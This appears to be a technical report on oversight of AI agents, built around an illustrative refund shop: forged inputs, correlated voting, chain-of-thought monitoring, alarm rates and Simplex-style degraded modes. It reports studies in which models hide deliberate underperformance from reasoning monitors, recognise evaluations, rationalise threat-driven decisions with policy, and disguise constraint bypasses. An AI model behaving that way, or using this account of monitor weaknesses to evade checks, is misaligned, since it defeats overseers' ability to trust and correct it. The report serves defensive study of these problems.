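The helper's reports often left out the warning signs. Opus 5 mentioned the missing provenance every time it opened the forged file itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 cases. These omissions don't fully explain the result, because Opus 5 still accepted the forgery in 21 of the 96 cases where the report included the warning. Opus 5 also took about half as many steps when it delegated. Wang and Mannby hypothesize that delegating removes the occasion to check, but they haven't tested this separately.

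The contrast between strong and weak readers holds only for forgeries that the strong reader can catch. A plain correction notice fooled GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, 172 times out of 180. When the notice had neither flaw, both products accepted it almost every time, with or without a helper. Upgrading the helper would therefore protect the shop only against forgeries with a visible defect.

Checking at the handoff catches an error before other agents build on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports that errors become harder to detect as agents rework them, and that the timing of a check matters more than the choice of tool. The shop's helper should return the order number, date and warehouse scan as separate fields, with a pointer to the original record, instead of a summary. The gateway can then compare those fields with the record before the refund agent pays. Wang and Mannby's attack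 failed in a code repository, where one quick search could check a claim.

If the shop can run only a few checks, it needs to know where errors do most harm. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how each agent in a group changed an error it received, then combined the measurements to predict the effect on the final answer. The predictions ranked conditions fairly well, and their correlation with the measured results averaged 0.84. Giving extra evidence to the agent the method picked raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over a system with no extra evidence, while increasing the amount of text processed by 16%. Some of that gain may come from the extra evidence itself rather than from the choice of which agent received it.

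### Votes among agents that share their mistakes

Another way to deal with a faulty agent is to have others outvote it. The Byzantine generals bound applies here too, so tolerating f Byzantine faults takes at least 3f + 1 replicas. When messages can be slow, a group of N replicas can wait for only N − f replies, since f may never answer. But the silent replicas may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the replies received are false. The N − 2f honest replies must outnumber those f, so N must be greater than 3f.

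If faulty replicas only crash, 2f + 1 are enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses this smaller number for AI agents by treating a model's errors as crashes, on the grounds that they are wrong but not malicious. An agent that gives a wrong answer hasn't crashed, but 2f + 1 agents can still be enough if trusted software collects every vote before deciding. The f + 1 correct answers then outvote the f wrong ones. The shop's gateway could count votes this way.

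Both bounds assume that no more than f replicas fail at once. Suppose three checkers review each claim, and each errs 10% of the time (an illustrative rate). If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

If three checkers are each wrong 10% of the time and always err together, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, so they protect the shop no better than one checker would. Copies of one model with the same prompt are likely to be much closer to this case than to making independent errors.

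Adding more copies doesn't solve the problem. If ρ is the correlation between any two checkers' votes, then N of them are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026). With a correlation of 0.5, three checkers count as 1.5 and fifteen count as 1.9. No number of them would ever count as more than two.

Different models make many of the same mistakes too. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between models that are individually accurate, so using more accurate checkers may make them less independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority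 vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority vote didn't always match it.

The agencies nevertheless recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. For the shop, three votes will be more reliable if the voters use different evidence. One agent could read the customer's message and another the order history, while ordinary software checks for the warehouse scan. A persuasive complaint might fool the first agent, but the other two voters would never see it.

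### Groups with a faulty member

Agents that have to reach agreement by talking to each other do badly even when none of them is faulty. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on one number between 0 and 50. Any number was valid if one of the agents had started with it. Of 600 simulations using two small Qwen3 models and no faulty agents, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller one 15.8%.

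When the researchers added one to four agents with instructions to disrupt the group, it succeeded even less often. The honest agents usually failed because they ran out of time, and they rarely settled on a corrupted value. In the shop, this kind of failure would produce a growing queue of unpaid claims, which is easier to notice and reverse than a run of false payments.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found that a small Llama model also failed at this kind of task, even when there were few enough faulty agents that classical theory guarantees some method will work. They then added a filter from that theory. Before each round, ordinary software discarded the highest and lowest proposals, as many from each end as there were faulty agents. Agreement rose to nearly 100%. The filter also worked when the software assumed six faulty agents but there were fewer,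 which matters because a real operator wouldn't know the number.

The faulty agents in that experiment pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer attacker could stay within the range of honest agents' answers. The filter also works only on answers that software can put in order, such as refund amounts, so it can't trim the extremes from a set of written reasons for paying a claim.

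*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) seems to contradict these results. It reports that groups of seven language-model agents often coped with more malicious members than the classical bound allows, in some tests as many as six. This is probably because the task was school mathematics, so an honest agent could redo the calculation and ignore six wrong answers. An agent can't determine by reasoning alone whether a parcel came back. The bound applies most directly when agents have only each other's reports to rely on.

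### The cost of trusting too little

Checking everything agents send would catch more errors, but it takes time and money. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) used a survival game to measure how models handle this tradeoff. Each of four agents knows the answer to one of four puzzles, and the team escapes when one agent volunteers the correct password, which combines the four answers. An agent can pay a coin to check another's puzzle. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteers it, and if nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random. Three agents ran the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong.

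Chen defined trust as a drop in checking compared with the same model playing without memory of earlier games. With a partner that was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also checked much less. GPT-5.4-mini checked only slightly less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7.

After the partner made a mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at that partner, while the two Claude models spread their extra checks over the whole team, including agents that had never been wrong. Two mistakes in a row also damaged trust more than two mistakes several games apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner after consecutive mistakes, compared with 24% when the mistakes were spread out.

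Suspicion hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash's survival. Across the games with an unreliable partner, it made the most checks and survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 made the fewest and survived 84% of the time. Rounds in which nobody volunteered a password accounted for 99% of Flash's deaths. Berdoz and colleagues found a milder effect. Telling their larger model that faulty agents might be present, when none were, reduced valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1%.

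Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. The game exaggerates the case against constant checking, though, because it charges for every check and kills agents for hesitating. The tests were also small, with five or ten runs per condition, and used simple arithmetic puzzles. At the refund shop, comparing a claim with the warehouse record costs almost nothing, and a delay only makes a customer wait. The gateway can therefore check the evidence for every payment, and the shop can limit only expensive checks, such as human review.

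The gateway should not let a model decide how to ration checks. The scripted partner in Chen's game made mistakes but never tried to deceive anyone, whereas a thief would target the agent with the best record, because the others have stopped checking it. The gateway can instead send a fixed share of every agent's claims, chosen at random, to a person. If it sends 5% and the person spots every false claim, a compromised agent will get about 20 false claims past the gateway on average before one is caught, worth $800 at $40 each. At 1%, it would get about 100 through, worth $4,000.

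## Supervising an agent whose reasoning cannot be relied on

Having a person review a random sample of claims helps only if that person can tell a bad decision from a good one. In the shop's third failure, the supervisor read fifty of the agent's explanations and could not tell, because the agent was giving in to threats to dispute a charge but citing the damaged-goods policy. Checks on data and identity would not have helped either, since the ledger was current and the credential was safe.

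### What a supervisor can read

A supervisor may have four kinds of evidence: the agent's written reasoning (also called its chain of thought), its explanations, its activations and its action log. Explanations are text the model writes for people, usually afterwards. Activations are the numbers inside the model as it computes each word, and researchers can search them for traces of a particular idea. The action log lists the agent's tool calls and their results.

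*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks what a supervisor can see of a model's thinking by how close it is to the actual computation. Activations come first, then the raw reasoning, then any version the provider has summarised or filtered, and last the explanation for users. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. For example, a summary may drop the hesitations and corrections that a supervisor would need to judge how firm the model's decision was.

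Many companies never see the raw reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries, and Google's programming interface returns a signature in place of the text, although people can read the text in Google's console. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model, up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity runs.

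The action log doesn't depend on the model's account of itself, but the agent must not be able to edit the log. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for logs that show any tampering. Jenkins and colleagues add that another company may control the logs a supervisor needs, and that detailed logs can expose the private data of the people the agent serves.

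Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the agent's choice. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect an agent's behaviour from its visible reasoning and actions. Li and colleagues argue that evidence for one doesn't establish the other. A faithful account may be too technical for the reader to judge, and when an agent's reasoning is misleading, an observer may still detect a problem from its actions, such as paying the same order twice.

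### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

By 2025, studies of written reasoning had produced mixed results. In a common test, researchers add a hint such as "I think the answer is A" to a multiple-choice question, then check whether the model follows the hint and whether its reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that models followed hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only one kind of hint. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that monitors reading the reasoning reliably caught leading models cheating on coding tasks.

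Emmons and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation for the difference. In the hint tests, the model could answer without writing any reasoning, so the text might only justify an answer it had already reached. They argued that the reasoning becomes monitorable if a task is so hard that the model has to work it out in writing.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on problems such as diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time and measured how often the model still got the right answer, using 1,000 runs for each estimate. If a model is right in 50% of runs with a fact and 40% without it, at least (50 − 40)/50, or 20%, of its correct answers depended on that fact. A second model judged whether the reasoning had used the fact or merely repeated it.

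The analysis included only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without written reasoning. Even in these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a note about the thyroid drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. A further test suggested that the two facts had acted mostly through the reasoning, because adding them just as the model settled on an answer had only 7% and 14% of their full effect.

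This is strong evidence against assuming that reasoning is complete because it is necessary. But the tasks were harmless, the largest model was small by current standards (31 billion parameters), and the method cannot show that a fact had no influence. Bürger and colleagues still expect an influence to become visible if the model has to reason about it for long enough. If they are right, a plan to defraud the shop over several days would be more likely to appear in the agent's reasoning than a customer's threat that affects a single decision.

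### Reasoning that gets shorter and harder to read

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there.

In the tests described in the accompanying system card, a monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out what another model had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything. With only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. It also did worse on Astra when it saw everything, but better when it saw only the actions and final answers. Some of that improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In one test, though,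 OpenAI attributes the better score to Astra hiding a violation less skilfully.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. When its reasoning was as long as Sol's, most of the gap closed. A gap remained in a test of destructive actions and in one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In both, something the testers had added to the task shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on what looked like independent grounds. The refund agent's appeals to the damaged-goods policy would look much the same.

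AISI also tested Astra on mathematics competition problems without written reasoning, rating each problem by how long it takes people. Astra solved half of the problems rated at 30.9 minutes, though it may have seen some of them in training. Sol reached the same success rate on problems rated at 3.6 minutes. AISI could generally follow Astra's compressed written reasoning, but found more phrases with unclear meanings and some early evidence that the reasoning gets harder to read later in a long task.

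In OpenAI's tests of reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to mislead. When OpenAI asked both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. However, Astra could not hide mathematical work that required long reasoning from a monitor with full access, which noticed it every time.

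OpenAI stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Other companies may be seeing the same trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning was still legible. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier version.

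### Long runs and model updates

An agent's reasoning can be faithful and readable even when the agent is following the wrong instructions. Suppose the shop's instructions take up 2,000 words and each claim adds 500 words of messages and tool results (illustrative figures, like all the shop's). After 400 claims, or 40 minutes of work, the instructions make up about 1% of the text. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the surrounding program eventually has to drop or summarise older material. If a summary turns "pay only after a warehouse scan" into "check returns before paying", the agent may start accepting a customer's word as a check. Its reasoning will match its actions, and a monitor reading the same summary will not detect a conflict.

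Al-Refai and colleagues recommend measuring goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned aim, directly instead of inferring it from completed tasks. The shop can prevent much of this drift by starting a fresh session with the full instructions for each claim. When a task runs for hours, the program can reinsert the original wording at intervals. In both cases, the monitor should compare the agent's actions with the shop's own copy of the instructions.

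Reading a model's activations may not get around the problem of misleading text. A probe is a small program trained to recognise an idea in a model's activations. Li and colleagues built probes for steps in a model's analysis of software security, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes worked well, but programs that read only the text did about as well. Suppressing the pattern that one probe had found changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. The pattern probably had some influence on the verdict, but the probe didn't fully explain it.

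A model update can also make a probe useless without any visible fault. The new model may represent the same idea with a different pattern of numbers, but the old probe will still produce a score. If the shop has a probe for decisions influenced by threats, a week of low scores after an update might mean the agent has improved or the probe no longer works. The shop should switch off automatic updates, test the probe on claims with known answers before each model change, and ignore its scores until it passes. Jenkins and colleagues list the evidence needed to recertify an updated agent as an open research question.

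### Evidence that doesn't depend on the reasoning

When written reasoning loses its value as evidence, the shop can fall back on four other checks, in this order:

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on actions and their effects | A second payment, a wrong amount, a missing scan | A permitted payment made for a bad reason |
| Comparison with past behaviour | A sudden change in what the agent approves | Faults present from the start, slow drift |
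| Test claims with known answers | Any fault the shop has thought to test for | Unexpected faults, an agent that recognises the tests |
| Human review | Unusual cases and errors of judgement | Most cases, because people see only a few |

The shop should apply rules first because software can check every payment against them before money moves. It should also check effects, for instance by comparing each hour's bank transfers with the orders marked as settled. OpenAI found that many severely destructive acts would be obvious from an agent's actions alone, but it could not reliably distinguish deliberate underperformance from an honest mistake that way.

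Comparing the agent's decisions with its past behaviour could reveal the problem with threats, provided the shop counts those claims separately. Suppose 500 claims a day mention a dispute with the bank, and the agent normally approves 60% of them, or 300. Random variation would typically move this number by about 11. If the agent starts approving 95%, the number rises to 475, far outside the normal range. The total number of refunds rises by the same 175, to 14,575, but this is easy to miss because the total normally varies by about 120 a day. The shop should compare against a fixed period when it knows the agent was working well. If it always compares against the previous week, a slow decline will also lower the standard used to detect it.

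A shop can also compare models before an update by replaying past work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Sol and Astra, using simulated tools, and had a monitor flag bad behaviour. Serious flags fell from 73 with Sol to 34 with Astra, but flags for searching for credentials became more common. After what happened at PocketOS, a shop might care more about that increase than about the drop in serious flags.

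Test claims can show why a number changed. The shop could give the agent 100 pairs of invented claims, identical except that one claim in each pair contains a threat, and send the payments to a test account. If the agent approves 95 claims with the threat and 60 without, at least (95 − 60)/95, or 37%, of those 95 approvals depended on the threat, by the calculation Bürger and colleagues use. The 200 claims would take the agent 20 minutes, and the shop could spread them through the day among real ones.

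Tests are less informative if the agent recognises them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of runs at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about the model either way. The shop should therefore make its test claims closely resemble real ones and replace them regularly.

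Human review comes last because people are slow and can check only a small share of the claims. This limit also affects the choice of degraded modes. People can notice things that nobody wrote a rule or test for, but Jenkins and colleagues warn that a confident explanation can lead them to trust a machine too much. At the shop, the reviewer should therefore decide from the customer's message and the order records before seeing the agent's explanation. Expert reviewers also disagree. In Li and colleagues' security study, two people judging the same analyses had an agreement score of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

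### Monitors that share the agent's faults

An AI monitor can read every claim, and the easiest one to set up is another copy of the agent's model. But if training has taught the model that a threatened dispute justifies a refund, the monitor will probably agree with the agent. Correlated errors cause the same problem in voting. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful refunds overall might catch almost none of those caused by a fault it shares with the agent.

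Li and colleagues' study shows that agreement among related models can be weak evidence that a judgement is correct. They asked a jury of three OpenAI models to assess security analyses written by three other models. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It marked only 4 of the 34 wrong analyses as wrong, and tended to call analyses partially correct. In one case, all three jurors accepted a claim about a memory error that could not have occurred. With stricter instructions, the jury rejected almost everything. The study did not compare this jury with one made up of models from different developers, so it doesn't show how many of the mistakes came from the models' common origin.

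In OpenAI's results, Sol's reasoning was more informative than Astra's when Sol acted as the monitor. This may be because a model is good at reading its own style, or because Sol writes more openly. In a coding test, for example, Astra tended to present a workaround as ordinary good practice, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a constraint.

The shop should get better monitoring from another developer's model than from a copy of the agent, but, as with voting, using different evidence probably helps more. A monitor that sees only the order records and the warehouse scan would miss a motive the agent had stated openly in its reasoning, so the shop may want a second monitor that reads the reasoning.

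### When most alarms are false

Even a good monitor's alarms can be nearly all false. The earlier illustration assumed 1.44 harmful refunds among 14,400 a day. At that rate, a monitor that catches 95% of harmful refunds and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 1.4 true alarms and 144 false ones a day, so under 1% of its alarms would be real.

In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, r the share of harmful actions caught and f the share of harmless actions flagged, the share of alarms that are real is

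rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When harm is rare, the rate of wrong flags (f) matters much more than the rate of catching harmful refunds (r). Catching every harmful refund would barely change the share of alarms that are real, but reducing wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 9%.

The shop could have a person check all 145 alarms, which at 30 seconds each would take about 73 minutes a day. The greater danger is that someone who has dismissed a hundred alarms in a row may, out of habit, dismiss the next one without looking properly.

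A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. The table assumes two checks that are each as accurate as the original monitor:

| Alarm rule | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1.37 | 144 | 0.9% |
| Both checks flag the refund, independent errors | 1.30 | 1.4 | 47% |
| Both flag it, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | At least 1.30 | 72 | Under 2% |
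| Either check flags it, independent errors | 1.44 | 287 | 0.5% |

If an alarm requires two independent checks to agree, the person reviews about three alarms a day, and nearly half are real. But the shop misses a harmful refund about once a week instead of once every two weeks, which costs it about $40 more over each two-week period. If the second check is a copy of the first, it may repeat many of the same false alarms, and the reviewer would still have most of the original work. For harms such as a leaked customer list, the shop might prefer an alarm when either check flags an action, because a single miss could cost more than years of extra reviewing.

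The calculation also assumes that harmful refunds are scattered, but the shop worries mainly about a long run of them. One monitor normally raises about one alarm every ten minutes. If the agent starts paying only false claims, it will raise more than nine a minute. A rule that alerts the supervisor after six alarms within ten minutes would catch this within about a minute. If ordinary alarms arrive at random, that rule would go off by mistake about once every three days. A product recall could also trigger it, since many honest customers would send similar claims at once.

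OpenAI's replay shows why alarms need different levels of urgency. Its monitor gave lower-severity flags to about 7,400 of Astra's tasks (13.62%), compared with 34 serious flags. OpenAI's live system pages its security team only for cases rated most urgent, but Astra sometimes avoided that rating in tests that simulated sabotage.

### How much weight readable reasoning should carry

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers and researchers disagree about how much a safety case should rely on reading the model's reasoning.

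Davies and Bearman call it one of the most valuable ways to monitor advanced AI and want developers to preserve it. They point to OpenAI's statement that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, had it been running. In their view, the method works only if five conditions hold:

- the model needs written reasoning for complex tasks;
- people can read that reasoning;
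- it reflects the real computation;
- the monitor catches harmful behaviour;
- the reasoning tells the monitor more than the actions alone would.

Researchers found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some of the relevant measurements, but none publishes all of them. The researchers want qualified outsiders to see the raw reasoning and check the results.

OpenAI also wants to preserve monitorability, but it regards training models to behave well as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It therefore released Astra despite the decline in monitorability. But its confidence in Astra's behaviour comes largely from tests, and it acknowledges that Astra's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring both weaken those tests. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond some limit, which it has not specified, without new ways to show that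 good behaviour carries over to new situations.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year, readable reasoning will very probably no longer serve its current purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would copy and extend a design reportedly used in Astra, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI is fairly sure that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

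Li and colleagues propose that a safety case specify which kind of reasoning the developer examined, what the monitor was supposed to detect, and which steps in the argument rest on tests and which on assumptions. This would stop a developer from using readable reasoning as proof that a monitor works, though it wouldn't settle the disagreement.

The evidence supports giving reasoning more weight when it reveals a problem than when it looks clean. If the refund agent writes that it is paying because of a threat, the shop has good reason to hold the payment, but it learns little if the agent cites the damaged-goods policy. The shop can therefore stop a refund over a suspicious passage, but it should never raise a spending limit or remove a check because the agent has given good explanations, even fifty of them. The shop should also avoid penalising the agent for its written reasoning during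 training, since Davies and Bearman warn that this can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing what it does.

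## Choosing degraded modes and when to switch

When a check on the refund agent's data, identity or reasoning fails, the shop has to decide what the agent may still do. Switching it off leaves 10 customers a minute without an answer, but leaving it alone could let it make a long run of bad payments. Between these options, the shop can switch the agent to a degraded mode, a defined way of running with fewer permissions or functions than normal. The shop should design these modes in advance because it won't have time during an incident.

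### Five modes for the refund agent

The shop could use the five modes in this table, listed from the most authority to the least. (The limits and triggers are illustrative, like all the shop's figures.)

| Mode | What the agent may do | What still works | Enter when | Leave when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Pay up to $200 a refund and $600 a minute | Refunds within a minute | All checks pass | Any trigger below occurs |
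| Small refunds only | Pay up to $50 a refund and $250 a minute, and propose larger ones | Most refunds, at once | The monitor raises six alarms in ten minutes | The past hour had ten alarms or fewer |
| Proposals without payment | Read orders and prepare refunds for a person to pay | All refunds, after a wait | The ledger copy is over five minutes old, or the identity service is silent | The service responds, the copy has stayed under two minutes old for 30 minutes, and the last 300 proposals were sound |
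| Read-only | Find records for staff | Staff decide claims with the records in front of them | The agent fails its test claims | Someone has fixed the cause and the agent passes new tests |
| Handover and stop | Nothing | Ordinary software acknowledges messages, and staff take urgent claims | Someone has stolen a credential, or the agent tries to bypass the gateway | A person approves a restart |

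Suppose four in five claims are for $50 or less, and that these average $25. In the small-refunds mode, the agent then pays out about $200 a minute. The cap of $250 a minute limits the loss over 30 minutes to $7,500, compared with $18,000 in normal mode. In the three lower modes, the payment tool rejects the agent's credential.

Proposals and read-only mode suit different faults. If the agent's copy of the ledger is out of date, a person can check its proposal against the original ledger and see the mistake. If the agent has started giving in to threats, its proposals will cite the damaged-goods policy, and a reviewer with 30 seconds for each will probably accept them. Read-only mode gives the reviewer the records without a recommendation. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, warns that an agent limited to advice can still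 waste time and mislead people, although agents that can make changes do more serious damage.

An agent may need to change modes when its environment changes, even if the agent itself has not. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests in a calm market. When the market becomes turbulent, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply, so the agent should switch to making smaller trades, seeking human approval or only giving recommendations. Similarly, a product recall could bring the refund shop thousands of claims unlike those in its agent's tests.

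Shajari also points out that two sets of permissions can differ without either being stricter. If the email service fails, the agent can still pay refunds, and if the payment tool fails, it can still write to customers. A single ladder of modes will sometimes take away a function that was still safe, but it leaves the shop with only five modes to build and test.

### Letting the worst signal decide

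Each of the three signals (inputs, identity and reasoning) supports operation up to a certain mode, and the agent runs in the lowest of those three modes.

| Inputs | Identity | Reasoning | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Sound | Normal |
| Sound | Sound | Doubtful (a burst of alarms) | Small refunds only |
| Unreliable (an old ledger copy) | Sound | Sound | Proposals without payment |
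| Sound | Doubtful (the identity service is silent) | Sound | Proposals without payment |
| Unreliable | Doubtful | Doubtful | Proposals without payment |
| Sound | Sound | Unreliable (failed test claims) | Read-only |
| Unreliable | Sound | Unreliable | Read-only |
| Any | Compromised | Any | Handover and stop |

The worst signal should normally determine the agent's mode, because strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. Up-to-date records don't make a stolen key safer, for example. In each of the shop's three original failures, two of the signals were sound, so an average would have looked reassuring. If the shop scored inputs and reasoning at 1 and identity at 0.1, the average would be 0.7.

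*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) suggests combining such scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them, so a very low score pulls the result down more than it would in an ordinary average. With equal weights, that would still give 0.46 here. Their design, which they have not tested experimentally, therefore rejects any option that breaks a hard rule before scoring. The shop can treat a stolen credential as breaking such a rule.

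This approach produces more false alarms. If each signal falsely indicates trouble 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will do so about 3% of the time, or 43 minutes a day. The shop can tolerate that if most false alarms lead only to the small-refunds mode. When several mild warnings arrive together, the shop could also reasonably switch to a lower mode than the one in the table, since the warnings may share one serious cause.

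The shop also needs to know which part of the agent's work has gone wrong. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* recommends measuring each stage separately, from fetching information to calling tools, and combining the results into one health state that automatically triggers a degraded mode. It warns that fixed alarm thresholds either go off too often during routine changes in traffic or miss a gradual decline.

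### The Simplex architecture

Engineers who design aircraft and other control systems have a well-developed method for switching between a capable component and a trusted one. Lui Sha described this method, called the Simplex architecture, in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to keep the safety of one subsystem while gaining the features of another.

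The complex controller performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. The simple controller does less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe. A switch chooses between them. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the rule it follows, which works like this:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The switch works out what state the system would be in after the command.
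3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there, the switch allows the command, even if nobody can tell whether the command is correct.
4. If it could not, the switch rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

The system has to switch to the simple controller while it is still in a state from which that controller can keep it safe. If an alarm goes off only after the system has left those states, the simple controller may no longer be able to make it safe again.

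Sha's main example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions the secondary controller can handle.

The refund shop can apply the same timing rule to money. Suppose it will accept a loss of up to $5,000 from one incident, and payments can continue for up to a minute after the switch acts. If the payments total $600 a minute, the switch must act when suspected losses reach $4,400, because the shop could lose another $600 before payments stop.

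Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch, the simple controller runs in time, and it works correctly despite every kind of fault the designers have assumed. A fallback that runs on the agent's own machine, with files the agent can edit, lacks the first property.

### Applying Simplex to language-model agents

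*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for physical systems with learned components, because completely verifying realistic versions of these systems is still infeasible. *GURU* (2026) extends Simplex to a hierarchy of AI agents for engineering and operations. The agents propose actions, a rules engine acts as the switch, and the trusted fallback is validated software, such as a solver or a collision-avoidance algorithm.

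Most language-model agents have no such fallback. The refund shop could have one, because an ordinary program could pay a refund whenever the warehouse has scanned the returned item, and engineers could check that program thoroughly. It would cover nine claims in ten if, as assumed earlier, one in ten involves no return. But nobody has a simple, verified program that can write software or negotiate a contract, so the only trusted alternative for agents that do those jobs may be to do nothing or call a person.

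The safe region is also hard to define. A system can measure an aircraft's speed and angle, or the total the shop has paid without a warehouse scan, but it can't measure whether a customer is telling the truth. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that checks an agent's proposed changes to cloud systems. The gate enforces its procedure, but the paper acknowledges that judgements about what a change means remain probabilistic. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that a single check can't be enough, because three things become checkable at different stages: whether an action matches the user's intent, whether it suits its surroundings and whether it is physically possible.

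*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves what a gate needs for its safety guarantee to hold whichever model is behind it. The gate must reliably identify a set of safe actions, the model must be unable to bypass the gate, and a certified fallback must take over when the model proposes an action outside the set. If these conditions are met, replacing the model can change how well the system performs but not the limit on its risk.

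Testing each proposal separately doesn't meet this standard if the model can keep trying. If a gate wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of approving at least one in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. The refund gateway avoids this because it takes the amount and card number from the order, so every attempt to use a different amount or card will fail.

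Wan and colleagues also proved a limit that better engineering can't remove. Suppose two customers each report that an empty box arrived, and the shop has identical evidence in both cases, but only one customer is honest. If the gateway pays the dishonest customer at most 5% of the time, it must refuse the honest one at least 95% of the time. In general, when two situations require different decisions,

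α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where α is the allowed risk of approving an unsafe action, β is the chance of failing to approve a useful one, and δ measures how far the available evidence can distinguish the situations. The shop can improve matters only by getting better evidence, such as the parcel's weight at dispatch.

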